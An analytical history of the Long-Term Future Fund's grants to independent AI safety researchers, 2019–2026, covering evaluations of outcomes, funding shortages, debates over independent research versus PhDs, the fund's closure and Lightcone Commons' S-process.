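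In the same August thread, a commenter noted that hardly any of the independent AI safety grantees posted online, apart from Turner and Manheim, and listed five people who they thought looked like better candidates based on their public writing. Habryka said he was also most excited about people who took part in public discussion, but few of them had applied. Some of the grants came from Zhu's networking instead.

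One of the five people on the list then replied that they had applied once, without much effort, and the fund had declined. They had no references because they knew few people in the research community, and they suspected that people often post online because they have no colleagues to talk to. If so, a fund that relies on references will tend to miss the people Habryka wanted. Wentworth, who was also on the list, received a grant in November 2019, which suggests that a lack of applications explained at least part of the pattern. But Wentworth had testimonials as well as public posts.

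### Weirdness as a warning sign

A hostile commenter in the April thread mockingly listed several grants, including $39,000 for "unsuccessful youtube videos", and said nothing more. Someone else thought the comment was rude but useful. A grantmaker should be very sure of the private reasons for a plan that looks absurd to outsiders.

Habryka replied that finding something weird is different from taking an outside view. He thought weirdness was a poor predictor of impact in either direction and depended heavily on wording. For example, the complaint about the videos rested on the word "unsuccessful", for which the commenter gave no evidence. He also believed that looking weird was the best predictor of whether a major effective altruist funder would reject a project.

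If he was right about the other funders, the odd-looking projects still in need of money should include some unusually good ones. His best example is the early arguments about AI risk, which, he wrote elsewhere in the post, had seemed weird to people who wanted experiments. But that example is a success picked in hindsight, and he had no figures for how odd projects do in general. The other commenter answered that a feeling of weirdness protects people from cults and manipulators when they cannot say exactly what is wrong. Habryka had already agreed that the feeling deserves attention, but he wanted funders to treat it as a reason to ask questions and thought most of them gave it far too much weight.

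### Follow-up

A reader asked whether Habryka planned to follow up on the grants and what success would look like for each. Habryka said the fund did not have the time, but he would review a grantee's past work if they applied again. He expected many to reapply and thought he would assess their work better when a decision depended on it.

The obvious problem is that people whose projects fail are less likely to ask for more money, so a fund that reviews only repeat applicants will see a higher success rate than its grants really had. The rule also didn't always work when people did reapply. In April 2019 Habryka recommended $25,000 for AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, and wrote that he would want to talk with its organisers much more before renewing. They applied again in August, sooner than he had expected, and he recommended a second grant without that conversation. He then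 learned that some of the feedback he had heard was about a different event. He disclosed all this himself and said he would not fund another camp without a proper investigation.

That August he also said he now thought follow-up was more important and might write shorter explanations to make time for it. The explanations were shorter in November, but *Long-Term Future Fund*, the post on that round, attributes this to other commitments, such as internal restructuring and fundraising.

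### Sempere's evaluation

In June 2021 Nuño Sempere published *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which evaluated the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Ozzie Gooen, who had received $70,000 in the April round for forecasting software, suggested the project, and Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done it. He searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee and mostly did not contact them, aiming for 80% of the value in 20% of the time. He asked whether each grant had achieved its stated purpose, or something about as valuable if the plan had changed.

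| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | 100% |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because people had told him things about them without expecting him to evaluate the work.

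Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, but they account for only 41% of the money. The shares differ because the six grants with little information were larger, averaging about $48,000 against $30,000 for the rest. Without those six, the 11 make up 65% of the grants and 63% of the money. Across all 23 grants, the share that did at least as well as expected would be between 48%, if all six failed, and 74%, if all six went well.

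Sempere wrote of a success rate of 30% to 40%, which he found intuitively disappointing, though he thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. His figure fits the share of grants that did better than expected, which was 35% of the 17 with a known outcome. Another reader worried that so many successes meant the fund had been too cautious. Sempere's table is not detailed enough to show which of them was right. On Habryka's heavy-tailed view, the value of a round depends on how good its best one or two grants were, and the table's top category does not separate modest surprises from major breakthroughs.

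In the discussion that followed, Sempere said that individuals had done better than organisations, although there were few organisations to compare them with. Most individuals with a research direction had visible results. Those without visible results seemed to have had vaguer plans, but he admitted that he might be calling a plan vague because it had failed. The two rounds contained only one upskilling grant, so the evaluation provides almost no evidence about paying people to study.

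Sempere also found that grantees who had already done similar work did significantly better, which supports Habryka's habit of looking at applicants' past work. It also suggests an easier way to assess strangers, since anyone can read a public record. But a fund that waits for a record favours people who can afford to work unpaid first.

Sempere published only two of his assessments of individual grantees, because a mistaken bad review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. One was of Robert Miles, who made the YouTube videos that the hostile commenter had called unsuccessful. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine released in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but could not tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor. The other assessment was of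 Kocherga, the community centre in Moscow. Its organiser told Sempere that the grant had kept the centre open until 2020, and that the centre supported itself after that. Sempere rated this grant as successful as expected.

Neither example is alignment research. The LTFF's renewals are a rough measure of how the researchers did. It renewed Turner's grant in January 2020 and Collman's later that year. Turner is the only one of the five alignment grantees from April 2019 who appears again among the individual alignment grants up to April 2020. The other four may have found jobs, changed fields or not applied. They may also have done work that is hard to see from outside. When Sempere followed up on some of the grants, it seemed to him that some had led to work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess.

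## Changes in the fund and in the case for independent research, 2020 to 2026

In April 2020 Habryka told donors that he was cutting the time he spent on the Long-Term Future Fund, partly because he had become less excited about how much good it could do at the margin. In his note in the fund's post on that round, he mentioned "a variety of reasons" that he hoped to explain later, but he didn't say what they were. He also saw only about a 40% chance that he would write longer explanations for that round or the next. But he did publish his account of Turner's second grant that September, and was still a member of the fund when it closed in 2026.

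Asya Bergal joined the fund's committee in June 2020 and became chair in February 2021. A manager who joined in January 2022 recalled in a 2024 post for the LTFF that there were serious talks at that time about closing the fund and having another organisation keep applications open for small grants. Many of the proposed replacements never appeared.

### Independent research or a PhD

Gleave's "fairly high bar" for independent research led to an argument online in 2021. A reader took it to mean that the LTFF was sceptical of funding independent researchers. Another LTFF manager denied this and said that almost no other funder had supported as many of them. But the manager thought independent research was a trap for certain people, who could waste a lot of talent on it and have a bad time, so each grant needed careful thought.

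The reader replied that graduate school carries the same risks and lasts five to ten times as long, so a funder should be five to ten times as hesitant to pay for it. The manager was even more reluctant to recommend graduate school than independent research, but not by that multiple, because many people leave a PhD that doesn't suit them. The manager also believed, without having counted, that the fund paid for far fewer people to attend graduate school than to work independently.

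The point about leaving is fair, although someone who gives up a doctorate after two years has still lost more time than someone whose six-month grant runs out. But a doctoral student also normally has a supervisor, colleagues and a qualification at the end. An independent researcher has to find a supervisor and colleagues without help, and can spend a year on a poor idea before anybody objects. Turner avoided this problem by doing alignment work inside a doctoral programme and asking for criticism in public.

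The reader suggested telling grantees that they could stop at any time and return the rest of the money. The manager thought the fund had done this a few times but was not sure.

### The funding shortage of 2023

The LTFF gave away about $10 million in 2022, more than ten times its payout in April 2019. A substantial part of its budget came from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which also paid all of EA Funds' running costs. Bergal had worked at Open Philanthropy since April 2021 while chairing the LTFF. Bergal's supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that EA Funds then belonged to. Small projects that had turned to the LTFF because Open Philanthropy would not consider them were therefore applying to a fund that depended on Open Philanthropy for money and shared staff with it, much as they had under Beckstead.

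In the summer of 2023, EA Funds announced that it would separate from Open Philanthropy. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, hoped this would make small and medium-sized projects less reliant on one funder and people more willing to disagree with that funder. EA Funds said Bergal planned to step down as chair that October. Instead of making a fixed grant, Open Philanthropy would give $2 for every $1 from other donors over the next six months, up to $3.5 million.

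Parikh believed the LTFF could spend $1 million a month on projects that met its standard. He expected about $120,000 a month in donations, which the match would raise to $360,000, leaving $640,000 worth of good projects unfunded each month. He calculated that a further $1.27 million in donations over the six months would close the gap, but he did not account for the limit on the match. Six months of grants would cost $6 million, and Open Philanthropy would pay at most $3.5 million of it, so other donors would have had to give $2.5 million, which is $1.78 million more than Parikh expected.

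Donors used up the whole match by 21 December, which required at least $1.75 million in under five months, about three times the rate he had forecast. Meanwhile the fund had become more selective. One manager wrote that they wanted enough money to return the standard to roughly its early 2023 level.

The shortage also led to a new argument for independent research. A fund manager who worked at ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, thought that more researchers were probably going to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, because the LTFF lacked money and there were few other jobs in or near AI safety. The manager knew of people interviewing for teams that make Anthropic's models more capable simply because they wanted some security and a job close to safety work. The manager suspected that a good fraction of the people the fund could no longer afford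 to support would be significantly less likely to join such a company if they had a grant.

These were impressions from conversations, and someone who hopes for a grant has a reason to mention the job they would otherwise take. The argument also assumes that the same person does more good outside the company. The manager supported this by arguing that when people from the AI safety community had advanced AI capabilities, nearly all of them had done so deliberately, with the main exception being work on training models with human ratings. If so, a researcher who studies alignment on a stipend is unlikely to speed up AI by accident, while one on a capabilities team is employed to speed it up. Habryka had the same worry in 2019, when he recommended paying Lummis to study.

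A second manager agreed, but only because money was so short that the fund was choosing among people Anthropic could already have hired. If the fund had more money, the manager would again pay less experienced people to learn, and expected those grants to carry a higher risk of advancing capabilities. The manager wondered whether Habryka would rather fund moderately good research than nearly any study grant. Another commenter thought it strange that anyone would want a "safety-adjacent" job and asked whether better career advice would help, though advice, while cheaper than a stipend, would not cover living costs.

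A grant also does little for a researcher who has nobody to learn from. In 2024, someone who distributed money through Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects directly, doubted that it was right to give talented young researchers one to three years of income with no questions asked, even with far more money available, because they might lack mentors, useful feedback, other support or access to the most advanced models. This objection is harder to answer than the comparison with a PhD because it concerns what the money buys. It applies less to people like Wentworth, who already had the attention of leading researchers, than to beginners.

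### What outside evaluators concluded

Giving What We Can, which advises donors, compared the LTFF with a fund run by the philanthropic adviser Longview. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, found no clear reason for a donor to prefer one over the other. Giving What We Can recommended both and planned to split the budget of its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them.

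This is a modest endorsement. The researchers had about ten working days for each organisation and spent much of that time on planning and correspondence. Townsend acknowledged that they had limited expertise in the area and that experts often disagree about whether a given grant does good or harm. Giving What We Can and EA Funds were also both part of Effective Ventures. The split was equal because the researchers could not tell which fund was better, so it is little evidence of whether grants to individual researchers had worked.

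Some donors remained suspicious. One commenter on the 2023 separation described EA Funds' infrastructure fund and the LTFF as a slush fund for friends, but added that this impression might be out of date or unfair to the LTFF. The complaint closely resembles those of April 2019, and the fund had paid out far more money in the four years between.

### The 2024 defence

The manager who had joined in 2022 defended the fund in late 2024. At a typical stipend of $100,000 a year, $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years of work. Split evenly, it might support five to ten people in training and two to five full-time independent researchers. The manager considered this the least that would be useful, and thought the fund needed well over $1 million a year to pay for enough technical research outside AI companies that some experts could criticise those companies without worrying about their next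 job.

The calculation gives the number of people the money would pay but does not estimate what they would achieve. The manager acknowledged this, noting that $1 million would also buy 200,000 to 250,000 bednets and that a full case would need cost-effectiveness estimates. The stipend is also more than three times Turner's $30,000 grant. With larger stipends, a fund has fewer chances to find an exceptional researcher, and each unsuccessful year costs more.

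By then the fund was making fewer grants to people at the start of their careers, because newer programmes taught them better. BlueDot Impact offered introductory courses, and the MATS Program paired people who already knew the basics with experienced researchers for a first project. In most MATS cohorts, more than two thirds of participants then applied to the LTFF, many with strong applications. The manager admitted that being a grantee was often a poor experience and thought that mentors and a structured organisation probably helped a lot.

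This partly answers the objection about mentorship, since people can learn from a mentor before they work alone. It should also make vetting easier, because a mentor has watched the applicant do research for months. But a capable person whom MATS rejects is in much the same position as the applicant without references was in 2019.

The LTFF also conceded that it often failed to communicate as frequently and openly as it aimed to. In 2019, Habryka had explained grants round by round. The fund later published payout reports covering 2022–2023 and 2024, and analyses of grants close to the cut-off. Applications were open all year, but response times varied.

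### Hiring, and the end of the fund

Habryka's explanation for the lack of staff had changed little since 2019. In a later discussion of why AI safety funders did not hire more people, he said very few competent people wanted to be full-time grantmakers, while many would advise or work about ten hours a week. A funder has to examine a part-timer's judgement as thoroughly as a full-time employee's, but gets perhaps a quarter of the work, and people in half-time roles tend to leave sooner. Competitive salaries were also hard to offer, because everyone around nonprofits worried about self-dealing.

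One participant suggested hiring professionals from ordinary foundations to check budgets and plans, with part-time advisers supplying the technical knowledge. This resembles the idea of an assistant, which Habryka was open to in 2019.

By 2026 Habryka objected to grantmaking as a full-time profession. He told Austin Chen of Manifund that grantmaking does not benefit from specialisation, because people who only make grants lose contact with the work they are judging. He thought Open Philanthropy had done well when its staff also researched and published their own ideas, and that it had since stopped. Besides thinking that good candidates were hard to find, he now thought that a full-time post could make a good grantmaker worse.

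EA Funds had left CEA in 2020, and the two decided to merge again as Effective Ventures wound down. CEA set a target date of 1 July 2025, and *Building sustainable momentum*, its report on that year, confirms that the merger took place. The LTFF ended soon afterward. Over nine years it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each.

Parikh announced the closure on behalf of EA Funds. He wrote that he and the other managers were stepping back because other funders had set up large programmes for technical safety research and career changes, and because the managers had work that seemed more valuable to them. He shared Habryka's doubts about full-time grantmaking. He also found that CEA's legal and reputational concerns had gradually narrowed which grants he was willing to consider. He named grants to individuals among the legally awkward ones,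 so the difficulty that CEA's rules had caused in 2019 had persisted.

The managers decided to direct about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants and similar projects, and to give about $0.9 million to the new Transformative AI Fund. That fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, so it is a test of the kind of arrangement Habryka distrusts. EA Funds expects its grants to be mostly below $150,000. It plans to publish quarterly reports with sample explanations of grants, but has not yet promised a response time. Individuals can apply, but Lundin's team believes the field has many ways to develop people and too few new organisations for them to join. Founders therefore fit the fund's priorities better than researchers who intend to remain independent.

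### Lightcone Commons and the S-process

Habryka put his own effort into a different system, the S-process (short for "simulation process"). He had helped build it for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and others. In 2023 he used it for a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* pointed applicants to past grants he thought particularly good, including some from the LTFF. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation he runs, says the programme distributed about $8 million. In July 2026 he launched Lightcone Commons, which opens the S-process to anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year.

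Several evaluators read applications, and each states how much they would value additional money for each project. These values fall as a project receives more. Funders then choose which evaluators to trust and how much money to put behind each. The software allocates money step by step to whichever project has the highest remaining value, and funders can see the resulting grants before they commit anything. If two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round.

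For example, suppose one funder is giving $3 million and another $1 million, and both want to pay a researcher $40,000. The first contributes $30,000 and the second $10,000. If only the second wants the grant, that funder pays all of it, even if the other evaluators rate it poorly. The S-process thus removes the bias towards consensus that Habryka complained about in 2019, and does so more completely than the committee's budget shares did. It also removes the veto that every LTFF manager had, which was a check on grants that might do harm.

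Evaluators can recommend people who have not applied, whereas in August 2019 Habryka regretted that he could choose only among applicants. Applying is also simple. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* lists four required sections, and individuals are eligible.

The platform may still suit applicants for small grants less well than applicants for large ones. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders allocate to them, or $20,000 for every $1 million. If the whole million went to strangers asking for $30,000 each, vetting them would take about 165 to 330 hours, based on Habryka's 2019 estimate of five to ten hours per person, and the evaluator would earn roughly $60 to $120 an hour. With the same vetting, ten grants of $100,000 would earn the evaluator $200 to $400 an hour. These rates exclude time spent on rejected applications.

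Evaluators for the older Survival and Flourishing Fund already had little time for each application. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator for both programs, describes a Survival and Flourishing Fund round with more than 200 applications and an official allowance of 30 hours. That is less than nine minutes each, although Mowshowitz consistently spent longer. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators concentrate on subjects they know and ignore the rest. They should judge the applications they read better as a result, but nobody has to read an unknown researcher's proposal.

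Habryka's audience has also changed. In 2019 he wrote for any interested donor or critic. On Lightcone Commons, funders can see all the applications and almost all the evaluations, while the public gets a report on what each round funded. He still admires public reasoning, and told Chen that GiveWell had earned donors' trust by letting them follow its arguments. But he also said his priority was now explaining the system to funders, whereas Lightspeed Grants had concentrated on applicants' experience.

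The first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million, some of it from the LTFF's remaining balance. Lightcone waived its 5% in fees on the LTFF's contribution so that Habryka's organisation would not profit from a decision by his own fund. A commenter on the closure replied that the more important conflict of interest was in choosing who received the grants, since in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

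The first round's grants had been decided by November 2026, and the second round is due to finish in January 2027. Habryka and Mowshowitz both expect much of the new philanthropic money to come from employees of AI companies, particularly Anthropic. In 2023 and 2024, LTFF managers had defended grants to independent researchers partly because the grants kept some researchers out of those companies and free to criticise them. A researcher funded by a company's shareholders is freer than one on its staff, but may still hesitate to criticise the source of the next grant.
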